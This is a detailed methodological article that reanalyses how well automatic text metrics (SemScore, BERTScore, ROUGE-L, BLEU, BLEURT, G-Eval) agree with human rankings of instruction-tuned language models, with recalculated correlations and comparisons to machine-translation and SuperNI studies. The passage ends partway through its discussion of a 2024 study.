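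The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 12. G-Eval-4, an LLM judge that uses GPT-4, ranked only eleven models.

| Model | Human grades | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BLEURT | G-Eval-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
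| text-davinci-001 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Alpaca | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct + SuperNI | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-3 + SuperNI | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| LLaMA | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

The published correlations include three versions of G-Eval and two of BARTScore:

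| Method | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 | 12 |
| G-Eval-4 | 0.855 | 0.863 | 11 |
| G-Eval-3.5 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 11 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 | 12 |
| G-Eval-3.5-instruct | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 | 12 |
| BARTScore (news summaries) | 0.788 | 0.621 | 12 |
| BARTScore (paraphrases) | 0.697 | 0.884 | 12 |
| BLEU | 0.667 | 0.865 | 12 |
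| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.485 | 12 |
| DiscoScore | 0.364 | 0.583 | 12 |

Two of these tau values don't match the printed ranks, which give 0.576 for BLEU and 0.818 for G-Eval-4.

Twelve models make 66 pairs. SemScore put 62 of them in the same order as the human raters, BERTScore 61 and ROUGE-L 59. SemScore and BERTScore differ only on GPT-4 and text-davinci-003. SemScore ranked GPT-4 higher, as the raters did, while BERTScore ranked it lower. One pair is too little to establish that SemScore ranks models better than BERTScore. SemScore's correlation with the human ratings (r) is also higher, but the paper gives no confidence interval for either coefficient.

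ROUGE-L and BLEU underrated the two strongest models. ROUGE-L ranked gpt-3.5-turbo below all three InstructGPT models, and BLEU ranked GPT-4 sixth and text-davinci-001 first. The two models' low rankings could be due to longer answers, since extra words lower the precision component of both scores, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

BARTScore is the log probability that BART, a language model, assigns to one text given the other. The version trained on news summaries had a higher tau than the version trained on paraphrases but a much lower r. DiscoScore, which is meant to measure how coherently sentences follow one another, ranked Alpaca first and had the lowest tau of any metric.

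### Why two of the judges are not comparable

Aynetdinov and Akbik ran G-Eval with the same prompt on three judge models, GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They did not want a model to grade its own answers, so they excluded GPT-4's answers when GPT-4 was the judge and gpt-3.5-turbo's when gpt-3.5-turbo was the judge. Each of these two runs therefore covers eleven models and 55 pairs.

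Excluding a model can make a high correlation easier or harder to reach. SemScore ranked GPT-4 correctly against every other model, so excluding GPT-4 lowers SemScore's tau from 0.879 to 0.855, the same as the published value for G-Eval-4. SemScore placed gpt-3.5-turbo too low, and excluding that model instead raises SemScore's tau to 0.927. Pearson's r can also change, especially when the excluded model is at one end of the range.

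Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was not one of the twelve models, graded all of them. Its tau of 0.840 was close to BERTScore's, and its r was lower than both BERTScore's and ROUGE-L's.

G-Eval-4 made one large error, ranking Alpaca last, below both base models. It put the other ten models in the same order as the human raters. The paper doesn't explain the error.

The LLM judges also didn't see the reference that the human raters had, so the study doesn't show how an LLM judge would compare with SemScore if both had it.

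### SemScore and BERTScore with the same underlying model

SemScore's small lead over BERTScore could come from its method, which compares whole texts instead of tokens, or from the model that produces the embeddings. BERTScore used a DeBERTa model with 48 layers, and SemScore used all-mpnet-base-v2, which has 12 layers but was trained to compare sentences. To separate the two explanations, Aynetdinov and Akbik also ran SemScore with BERTScore's DeBERTa model. They tried representing each text by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text.

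| Method | Underlying model | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| SemScore, average of tokens | DeBERTa | 0.870 | 0.929 |
| BERTScore | DeBERTa | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| SemScore, special token | DeBERTa | 0.756 | 0.892 |

Aynetdinov and Akbik conclude that SemScore compares favourably even when it uses a model that was not trained for sentence embeddings. The table supports this only for tau and only for the averaged version. That version's tau-b of 0.870 corresponds to 61 pairs in the right order, four in the wrong order and one tie, while BERTScore had 61 right and five wrong. BERTScore had the higher r. With the same underlying model, neither method is clearly better, and how SemScore builds its vector matters more than the choice between SemScore and BERTScore.

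### Five scored answers

The paper prints scores for five short answers. The GPT-4 judge's scale runs from 1 (best) to 4.

| Instruction | Human grade | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a post seeking collaborators | A | 0.722 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Find a code snippet for "Python loop" | A | 0.490 | 0.665 | 0.250 | 1 |
| Name the genres of *Manifest* | B | 0.913 | 0.855 | 0.667 | 1 |
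| Find words that match "H_AR_" | C | 0.423 | 0.604 | 0.222 | 1 |
| Name the part of speech of a word | D | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0 | 4 |

In the coding task, the reference is a loop that prints a list of fruits, with a comment in English above it. The model wrote a loop that prints the numbers from 0 to 9, which is an equally good example. Not counting punctuation, the reference has 17 words and the answer has seven. Their longest shared sequence is "for", "in", "print", so ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (17 + 7) = 0.25.

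SemScore was not much better here, giving the loop 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.423 it gave the list of words that mostly broke the required pattern. Aynetdinov and Akbik had expected a higher score because the underlying model's training data included code. They suspect that the comment and the fruit names influenced the reference's embedding too much, since earlier research had found that such models give nouns extra weight.

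In the part-of-speech task, the reference is "verb" and the model just repeated the sentence it was meant to analyse. Its answer, graded D, has a BERTScore of 0.380, by far the lowest of the five. Aynetdinov and Akbik think this score doesn't suit a D, but raw BERTScores have no fixed meaning. SemScore and BERTScore both order the answers well except for the one about *Manifest*, which they place above the two A-grade answers. The GPT-4 judge gave its best score to four of the five, including the B and the C.

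Aynetdinov and Akbik open their paper with an example about a safe arrival. Wang and colleagues print three remarks as the reference for that instruction, including "So, bulletproof vests actually work!" Aynetdinov and Akbik show only the first remark and calculated the example's BLEU and ROUGE-L from it alone. They don't say whether they also shortened the reference in the main comparison.

### How did they run BLEURT?

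BLEURT's most surprising result is ranking GPT-3 first, when the human raters put that model eleventh. The paper does not establish how much of this discrepancy is due to BLEURT itself. The paper mislabels BLEURT as "reference-free", but this is probably only a slip in the description, because Google Research's BLEURT software requires a reference as well as a candidate.

The paper also doesn't name the checkpoint, or trained version, of BLEURT. If a user doesn't specify one, Google Research's software loads a tiny test model described in its documentation as "very inaccurate". A widely used wrapper from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code, has the same default. The test model has two layers and the recommended BLEURT-20 has 32, according to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the documentation of the available versions.

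Truncation may also have helped GPT-3's BLEURT score. Depending on the checkpoint, BLEURT processes at most 128 or 512 tokens of reference and answer together and cuts off the rest. Wang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. GPT-3 often kept generating text after it should have stopped, and any repetition after the cutoff would not have affected its score. Only the original BLEURT settings and scores could confirm this explanation.

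The released code doesn't show which version of BLEURT the study used. Hugging Face's *SemScore metric*, the program published with the paper, calculates only SemScore. It averages the token vectors of each text, takes the cosine of the two averages and multiplies it by 100, cutting off texts that are too long for the underlying model. The release by Aynetdinov and Akbik includes no scripts for the other metrics and no human grades. Because the BLEURT version is unknown, the 0.485 is weak evidence against the recommended one.

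Even a well-chosen BLEURT checkpoint would have been at a disadvantage on open requests. Google Research says most of its training ratings came from people who judged whether a translation adequately expressed the meaning of the reference.

### The conclusion and its stated limits

Aynetdinov and Akbik conclude that SemScore has the strongest correlation with human evaluation, "even outperforming LLM-based metrics", and that it doesn't require paying for or having access to a commercial LLM judge. They also argue that it is easier to reproduce, because OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time, while anyone can keep a copy of a small public model. Their argument about cost and reproducibility is stronger than the one about accuracy, because SemScore's lead over BERTScore is a single pair of models and its lead over G-Eval-4 disappears when both rank the same eleven models.

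The SemScore paper lists three limitations. The metric depends on its underlying model, so the paper recommends that everyone use all-mpnet-base-v2 or state which other model they used. The metric also needs at least one reference that a person has written or checked. Finally, the dataset is small and leaves out traditional language tasks such as summarisation, although the paper describes it as realistic because people use language models for many kinds of requests.

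*Metric Card for SemScore*, the program's documentation, describes the correlation with human judgement as strong "on a system-level". It also says that better embedding models have appeared since the paper, and the program lets users choose one. A newer model might improve SemScore, but the published correlations apply only to all-mpnet-base-v2 and the DeBERTa variants.

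## How the SemScore ranking changes when models are left out

Aynetdinov and Akbik report one Kendall's tau per metric, calculated across all twelve models. Recalculating tau from their table of ranks with some models left out shows how much a result depends on one or two models. The tau values below for smaller sets of models come from this recalculation and do not appear in the SemScore paper.

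### Counting one metric's errors

BLEURT is a good example because its overall tau was only 0.485. The table lists the models from best to worst by human grade. A pair is discordant if the model further down the table has the better (lower) BLEURT rank, so each model's count is the number of models below it with a lower BLEURT rank.

| Model, in human order | BLEURT's rank | Lower ranks further down | Discordant pairs |
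|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-001 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct | 8 | 1, 7 | 2 |
| Alpaca | 9 | 1, 7 | 2 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct + SuperNI | 11 | 10, 1, 7 | 3 |
| GPT-3 + SuperNI | 10 | 1, 7 | 2 |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 12 | 1, 7 | 2 |
| GPT-3 | 1 | none | 0 |
| LLaMA | 7 | none | 0 |

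That makes 17 discordant pairs out of 66, so 49 are concordant and tau is (49 − 17)/66 = 0.485, as published. Fifteen of the 17 discordant pairs involve GPT-3 (rank 1) or LLaMA (rank 7), the two base models. Without them, only two discordant pairs remain. BLEURT ranked gpt-3.5-turbo below text-davinci-003 and reversed two of the weaker GPT-3 variants.

### Without the base models, BLEURT moves from last to first

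The same count gives these values of tau for the other metrics. The third column shows the lowest and highest tau after leaving out any one of the twelve models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which compares scores for AI agents with outside measures of their performance, reports the same kind of leave-one-out range beside each tau because it compares few models.

| Metric | All 12 models | Any one left out | Without GPT-3 and LLaMA | Top five only |
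|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.855 to 0.927 | 0.867 | 0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.818 to 0.891 | 0.822 | 0.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.745 to 0.855 | 0.733 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.576 | 0.491 to 0.673 | 0.422 | −1 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.418 to 0.745 | 0.911 | 0.8 |

BLEURT has the lowest tau of these five metrics on all twelve models, but the highest on the ten that were trained to follow instructions. This change requires leaving out both base models. Without GPT-3 alone, BLEURT's tau is 0.745, still below ROUGE-L's 0.782 on the same eleven models. Of the 66 possible pairs of models, the two base models are the only pair whose removal puts BLEURT level with SemScore or ahead of it.

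Sorting the discordant pairs by the kind of models involved shows where each metric went wrong:

| Pairs | Number | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the top five | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Within ranks 6 to 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between those two groups | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A tuned model and a base model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
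| The two base models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All pairs | 66 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

SemScore, BERTScore and ROUGE-L made no errors on the 45 pairs in the third and fourth rows, where the two models come from different quality groups. These easy pairs are two thirds of the total and raise tau for all three metrics. The metrics differ mainly in the first row.

Deutsch and colleagues found a similar effect in summarisation, although they selected pairs of systems by the gap in the metric's own scores. On their set of sixteen systems, BERTScore's tau was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. They recommend reporting a new metric's correlation for several gap sizes.

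### Is BLEURT bad or good at this task?

Developers often use a metric to check whether training a base model to follow instructions improved it, and ranking GPT-3 first is a serious failure for that purpose. The twelve models allow eight such comparisons: GPT-3 with each of the seven models built on it, and LLaMA with Alpaca. BLEURT scored the base model higher in all eight, while the other four metrics and the human raters always scored the trained model higher.

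The failure matters less to someone choosing between two finished assistants, since neither is likely to be a base model. The 0.911 is then more relevant than the 0.485, but it is weak evidence that BLEURT is better than SemScore, because on the ten tuned models BLEURT ordered two pairs wrongly and SemScore three. In the top five, they differ only in that SemScore ranked gpt-3.5-turbo below text-davinci-002 and BLEURT didn't.

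Five models is also a very small sample. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of these (12%) have a tau of at least 0.6 with the human order, so a metric that ranked at random would do at least as well as SemScore 12% of the time. Five orders (4%) reach BLEURT's 0.8. BLEU's −1 is the least likely of these results to arise by chance, because only one order is a complete reversal. These percentages would be valid only if someone had chosen the five models before looking at the ranks. Here the choice came afterwards, and a search through enough subsets will usually find one that makes a given metric look good or bad.

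*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic method for evaluating generated reports, chooses a subset more fairly. Its data contain 59 entries, each a set of outputs from a competing team, and many weak entries could have inflated the correlations. The researchers therefore recalculated tau on the twelve entries that the teams had marked as their highest priority, a choice that did not depend on the results. The full method's tau changed by only 0.01. Excluding base models could have been an equally sound rule if Aynetdinov and Akbik had announced it in advance, since they set out to compare instruction-tuned models.

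The paper doesn't say which version of BLEURT it used, so it is also unclear whether the fault lies in BLEURT or in how the study ran it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) insert artificial errors into texts and check whether a metric's score falls as much as it should. They found, for example, that BERTScore doesn't fall as much as it should when a summary is cut off. A similar experiment on BLEURT would help, and the natural one would be to add repetitive or irrelevant text to the end of good answers, since GPT-3 often produced such text.

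This would be an example of system dependence, as defined in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*. The paper measures it by converting a metric's scores to the human rating scale, calculating how far the metric overrates or underrates each system, and taking the range of those errors. A metric that overrated every system equally would have a range of zero and would still rank them correctly. BLEURT ranked the systems incorrectly because it overrated GPT-3 far more than the others.

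### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had met this problem several years earlier. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn reanalysed the 2019 WMT translation contest to see how much the correlations depended on systems that were much better or worse than the rest. They first needed a rule for finding such outliers. The usual one, which looks for scores many standard deviations from the mean, works badly because the outliers themselves shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation. They used medians instead. For human scores s, they calculated the median absolute deviation (MAD) and then a robust score z for each system:

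MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

The outlier rule removed every system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose five systems have human scores of 70, 72, 73, 75 and 40. The median score is 72, and the systems' distances from it are 2, 0, 1, 3 and 32. The median distance is 2, which is multiplied by 1.483 to give a MAD of 2.97. The last system's z is (40 − 72) / 2.97 = −10.8, so the rule removes it. The other four have z values between about −1 and 1, so they stay.

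The rule excludes systems based only on their human scores. A system with ordinary human ratings but a very inaccurate metric score stays in the data because it is evidence of a fault in the metric.

The table gives Pearson's r before and after removal. YiSi-1 compares a translation with a reference using contextual embeddings, as BERTScore does. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source sentence instead.

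| Translation direction | Systems | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22, then 20 | 0.97, then 0.81 | 0.99, then 0.92 | 0.92, then −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 11, then 9 | 0.85, then 0.58 | 0.99, then 0.89 | 0.34, then 0.69 |
| Lithuanian to English | 11, then 10 | 0.96, then 0.97 | 0.98, then 0.98 | 0.44, then 0.35 |
| Gujarati to English | 11, then 10 | 0.83, then 0.97 | 0.92, then 1.00 | −0.57, then 0.82 |
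| English to Russian | 12, then 11 | 0.98, then 0.95 | 0.99, then 0.98 | −0.77, then 0.13 |

For English to German, BLEU correlated with human ratings almost as well as YiSi-1 across all 22 systems, but not after the two outliers were removed. YiSi-2 had an r of 0.92 with the outliers included, although its scores had no relation to the human ratings of the other twenty systems. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten systems from the 22, every metric they tested had an r above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system.

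Outliers can also make a good metric look poor. For Gujarati to English, most metrics gave one poor system too high a score, and removing it raised their correlations. BLEURT's result on the twelve language models resembles YiSi-2's for that language pair, where r rose from −0.57 to 0.82. YiSi-2 made the same kind of error for English–Russian, but there its scores had almost no relation to quality among the remaining systems either. Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because the metric's error on the outlier is real. Following that advice, a report on BLEURT would give both the correlation with the outlier, 0.485, and the correlation without it, 0.911.

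Their paper also gives a reason to be careful with the top-five results. They calculated r for every group of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking, from the worst four to the best four. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Across languages, the correlations became more stable as the groups grew, but they did not consistently get worse as the systems got better. A low correlation among the best systems can therefore be noise from a small group with similar scores rather than a failure of the metric.

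Perlitz, Gera and colleagues found the same instability when they compared whole benchmarks for language models in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024). Tau between the rankings of Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, another test of chat models, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. Agreement was also lower for models ranked next to each other than for the same number of models chosen at random. The researchers recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range, and reporting results for closely ranked models separately. The SemScore study's twelve models are enough by this standard, but eight of them are GPT-3 or versions of it.

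Small differences in metric scores were unreliable in translation even with more data. Mathur and colleagues examined 1,362 pairs of systems across all the languages in the contest. Human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points, and in about a quarter of the pairs with a difference of 3 to 5 points.

### Most of the errors involve two sets of raters

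The result is more surprising when models are left out according to who graded them. Wang and colleagues graded the eight older models, and Aynetdinov and Akbik graded the four they added.

| Set of models | Pairs | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older models, tau | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 | 0.429 |
| Four added models, tau | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
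| One model from each set, discordant pairs | 32 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Within each set, SemScore, BERTScore and ROUGE-L all ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did. All their errors, and so all the differences between their tau values, come from the 32 pairs with one model from each set. The human order of those pairs is reliable only if both groups of raters were equally strict.

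A simple difference in strictness can't explain all the errors, though. If the new raters were too generous, that could explain why gpt-3.5-turbo got better human grades than two older models that SemScore ranked above it. But SemScore also ranked Alpaca and LLaMA above older models with better human grades, and to explain that, the new raters would have to be too harsh. Alternatively, the added models may write in a different style from the GPT-3 variants, and the metrics may respond to it. Telling the two explanations apart would require one group of raters to grade all twelve models.

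### One model decides how the GPT-4 judge compares

The published tau values for BLEU and G-Eval-4 don't match the printed ranks. BLEU's ranks contain 14 discordant pairs, but a tau of 0.667 requires 11. G-Eval-4's contain 5, but a tau of 0.855 requires 4. With the lower taus calculated from these ranks, BLEU stays between BARTScore and BLEURT, but G-Eval-4 falls from joint second to fifth, behind BERTScore and G-Eval-3.5-instruct.

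All five ranking errors made by G-Eval-4, the GPT-4 judge, involve Alpaca. Without Alpaca, G-Eval-4's tau is 1 and SemScore's is 0.867 on the remaining ten models. On all eleven models, SemScore is ahead by 0.855 to 0.818. Aynetdinov and Akbik's claim that SemScore outperforms the LLM judges therefore holds for G-Eval-4 only when Alpaca is included.

SemScore's lead over BERTScore is just as thin, and different raters graded the two models behind it, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003.

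### How uncertain are the Pearson correlations?

It isn't possible to recalculate Pearson's r for smaller sets from the ranks, because r depends on each model's actual average score. But its uncertainty can be estimated from r and the number of models n with Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

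With twelve models the standard error is 1/3, so a 95% interval extends 1.96/3 = 0.653 on either side of z. SemScore's r of 0.970 gives a z of 2.092 and an interval from 1.439 to 2.746. Converted back to r, that interval is 0.89 to 0.99. The intervals in this table are also new calculations.

| Metric | Published r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.970 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| BERTScore | 0.944 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
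| ROUGE-L | 0.933 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| G-Eval-3.5-instruct | 0.911 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| BLEU | 0.865 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | −0.12 to 0.83 |

The first five intervals overlap, but this doesn't prove that the metrics are equally good. Each interval describes how much one metric's r might vary with a different sample of models. All the metrics scored the same models and were compared with the same human grades, so a sample that is easy to rank will raise all the correlations together. The difference between two metrics can therefore be much less uncertain than either value alone. SemScore and BERTScore do make many of the same mistakes, since BERTScore also got all four of SemScore's discordant pairs wrong. In translation, Mathur and colleagues found that more than half of any metric's wrong decisions were common to all five metrics they compared. A proper test of the difference, such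 as the Williams test that WMT uses, also needs the correlation between the two metrics' scores, which the SemScore paper does not give.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Fisher's formula assumes that the models are drawn independently from a population in which the two sets of scores are jointly normal. Eight related GPT-3 models are not independent, and an outlier like BLEURT's score for GPT-3 doesn't fit a normal distribution.

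Intervals of this kind don't account for how the researchers chose their models. *BenchScope* (2026) reports an example from a public leaderboard of language models. Among 188 models, scores on two tests, MATH and MuSR, had a Spearman correlation of −0.635, with a 95% interval from −0.714 to −0.540. Among all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was positive, so the entire interval had the wrong sign for the full population. This was mostly because the smaller set had a different mix of model sizes. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* similarly warns that such figures depend on the range of models included, because general ability rises with training compute and release date. The models in the SemScore study range from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4.

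### Correlations for single applications

Aynetdinov and Akbik's paper gives separate correlations for fifteen applications, each with at least six test cases, but only for the four added models. Four models make six pairs, so without ties the absolute value of tau can only be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1.

The printed table also contains many values of 0.183, 0.548 and 0.913. Tau-b produces these values when two of the four models have the same average human grade but the metric scores them differently. That leaves five pairs to order, and a metric that orders all five as the raters did gets the highest possible value, 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.913. It could score higher only by giving the two tied models exactly the same score.

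These are the averages over the fifteen applications:

| Method | Mean absolute tau |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.87 |
| SemScore | 0.85 |
| BARTScore (paraphrases) | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.73 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| DiscoScore | 0.46 |
| BLEURT | 0.44 |
| G-Eval-4 (three models) | 0.31 |

The paper says that SemScore "compares favorably" overall. It has the same value as BERTScore in thirteen of the fifteen applications. They differ on Twitter, where SemScore is higher (1 against 0.667), and on Overleaf, a website for writing scientific documents, where BERTScore is higher (1 against 0.333). BERTScore's average is slightly higher, but two applications with four models each are too little data to show which is better.

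The absolute values are a bigger problem, because without the sign a metric that ranks the models in exactly the wrong order looks perfect. BLEU's −1 on the top five models would appear as 1. This doesn't affect the main results for twelve models, since the ranks show that all the metrics tend to place better models higher. No ranks are published for the single applications, so a value of 0.667 there could mean that a metric put five of six pairs in the right order or only one. BLEU is the most doubtful case, because over the whole dataset it ranked GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and Alpaca in reverse order. Reversing the grade scale, so that A counts as 4, would have made it unnecessary to drop the signs.

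Taking absolute values also raises the score expected by chance. If a metric ranked four models at random, its tau would average zero, but the absolute value would average 0.39. BLEURT's 0.44 and DiscoScore's 0.46 are only slightly higher. For three models, the average absolute value would be 0.56, well above G-Eval-4's 0.31, but this doesn't mean G-Eval-4 is worse than random. Its usual mistake was to rank LLaMA above Alpaca, which leaves two of three pairs in the right order and gives a tau of 0.333.

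Other researchers have been more cautious about correlations over so few systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three systems per language and uses Spearman correlations only to describe the rankings, since swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of metrics for factual accuracy, had at most six systems per dataset. It considered correlations unreliable at that size, so it moved them to an appendix and instead reported the share of system pairs ranked in the wrong order. For a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, that share averaged 26%.

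### BLEURT's better showing in 2021

BLEURT had done well in an earlier comparison. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) collected human ratings from eleven datasets, including translations, simplified sentences, image captions, summaries and answers to questions. It calculated Pearson's r between each metric and the human ratings of correctness, using individual outputs rather than model averages. The values below use a single reference, as in the SemScore study.

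| Task (dataset) | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore (F) | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT 2019) | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.205 | 0.228 |
| Simplification (Asset) | 0.299 | 0.430 | 0.614 | 0.681 |
| Image captions (Flickr8k) | 0.322 | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.532 |
| Summaries (REALSumm) | 0.376 | 0.426 | 0.393 | 0.341 |
| Open questions (EfficientQA) | 0.108 | 0.354 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| Questions about images (OK-VQA) | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.062 | 0.152 |
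| Mean of all eleven datasets | 0.287 | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.399 |

The means in the last row are recalculated from the individual results. The averages that Scialom and Hill print are about a third as large (13.7 for BLEURT, where 100 is a perfect correlation) because they equal the sum of the eleven values divided by 32 rather than 11. The error is the same for every metric, so it doesn't change their order.

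BLEURT's lead was small. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a mean of 0.388, and BLEURT's lead over it shrank to 0.416 against 0.412 when the metrics could use all the available references. Scialom and Hill were surprised that a metric trained on ratings of translations did so well on other tasks. BLEURT's advantage came mostly from translation, simplification and captions, where a good output stays close in meaning to the reference. ROUGE-L did considerably better than BLEURT on open questions, the task in the collection most like answering instructions. All of the metrics did poorly on questions about images.

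## ROUGE-L on Natural Instructions: short answers and long answers

Much of ROUGE-L's popularity as a score for instruction-tuned models comes from one collection of tasks, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, or SuperNI (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). It contains 1,616 language tasks, each with a written instruction, from 88 contributors. Some tasks require a label, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, and others require a title or a rewritten question. The collection lists one or more acceptable answers for each input. Two of the GPT-3 variants in the SemScore study were trained on SuperNI.

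The team set aside 119 English tasks for testing and wanted one metric for all of them. Exact matching would have suited the label tasks but not the title-writing tasks. ROUGE-L works on any text, and it gives partial credit when a model puts the right label inside a longer sentence. Researchers still use it on this collection. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that its new training method beat the best earlier methods by an average of 2.68 ROUGE points on six models.

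### What the correlation of 0.998 compared

*Super-NaturalInstructions* checks ROUGE-L in two ways. The first, which uses no human ratings, compares ROUGE-L with accuracy for several models on task types that mostly have very short answers, and finds a Pearson's r of 0.970. A high correlation was almost certain, because a one-word answer scores 1 on both measures if it matches a one-word reference and 0 on both if it doesn't.

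In the second check, crowdworkers compared model answers with the references on ten inputs from each of 60 randomly chosen test tasks. For each input, one worker saw the model's answer next to the reference and either chose the better one or called it a tie. A model's human score is the percentage of its answers that workers rated at least as good as the reference.

| System | Human score | ROUGE-L |
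|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| T0 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| InstructGPT | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion parameters | 64.1 | 54.3 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion parameters | 76.9 | 62.0 |

Tk-Instruct is the team's own model. The two columns have a system-level correlation of 0.998 across the five systems. Excluding the one system that isn't a language model lowers the correlation only to 0.995.

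Kendall's tau, which the paper doesn't report, is 0.8, because ROUGE-L ranks InstructGPT below the smaller Tk-Instruct and the crowdworkers rank it slightly above. The human ratings of the two models differ by only about three answers out of 600, but their ROUGE-L scores differ by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the 2.68-point gain reported in 2026. People may not notice a difference of that size between two models.

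The check also provides little evidence about any particular kind of task, because both columns average over a mixture of tasks. Six of the twelve categories in the test set, including textual entailment and word analogies, have answers that researchers normally score by exact match. ROUGE-L could rank the systems well on those categories and badly on titles, and the difference would hardly be visible in the averages. The human score has a similar bias, since workers judged every answer against the reference.

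Wang, Mishra and colleagues noted that when a task asks for a small change to a text, a program that changes nothing can get a very high ROUGE-L score. On grammar correction, copying the faulty sentence scored 87, compared with 86 for InstructGPT and 88 for the larger Tk-Instruct. They also noted that the collection leans towards short answers.

### Twenty tasks with human grades for every answer

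In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) looked at different kinds of task separately. They chose 20 of the 119 English test tasks, some with short answers and some with long ones, and took 15 inputs from each. They also used GPT-3.5 to translate all 300 inputs into Swedish.

The answers came from three base models: GPT-SW3, which was trained mainly on Nordic languages and English, and two sizes of LLaMA 2. The team trained three versions of each model, one on English instructions, one on Swedish instructions and one on a mixture of the two. The single-language versions answered only in their training language, and the mixed versions answered in both. This gave twelve configurations, six for each test language, and 3,600 answers.

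Three paid raters, all fluent in both languages, graded every answer from 1 to 3 for naturalness, relatedness and correctness. They could see the reference but were told to use their own judgement. Nearly every answer sounded natural (99 on a scale of 0 to 100), so naturalness couldn't separate good answers from bad ones, and the analysis uses correctness alone. Correctness scores were much lower, from 35 to 47 for the English configurations.

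The team combined the three correctness grades by majority vote, so grades of 3, 3 and 1 became a 3 rather than an average of 2.33. At least two raters agreed on 93.5% of the answers. The rest, where all three disagreed, got a 2. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.63.

The study tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but not BLEU or BLEURT. It also tested GPT-4 as a judge, giving it the same grading instructions as the human raters. GPT-4 graded every answer twice, once with the reference in its prompt and once without.

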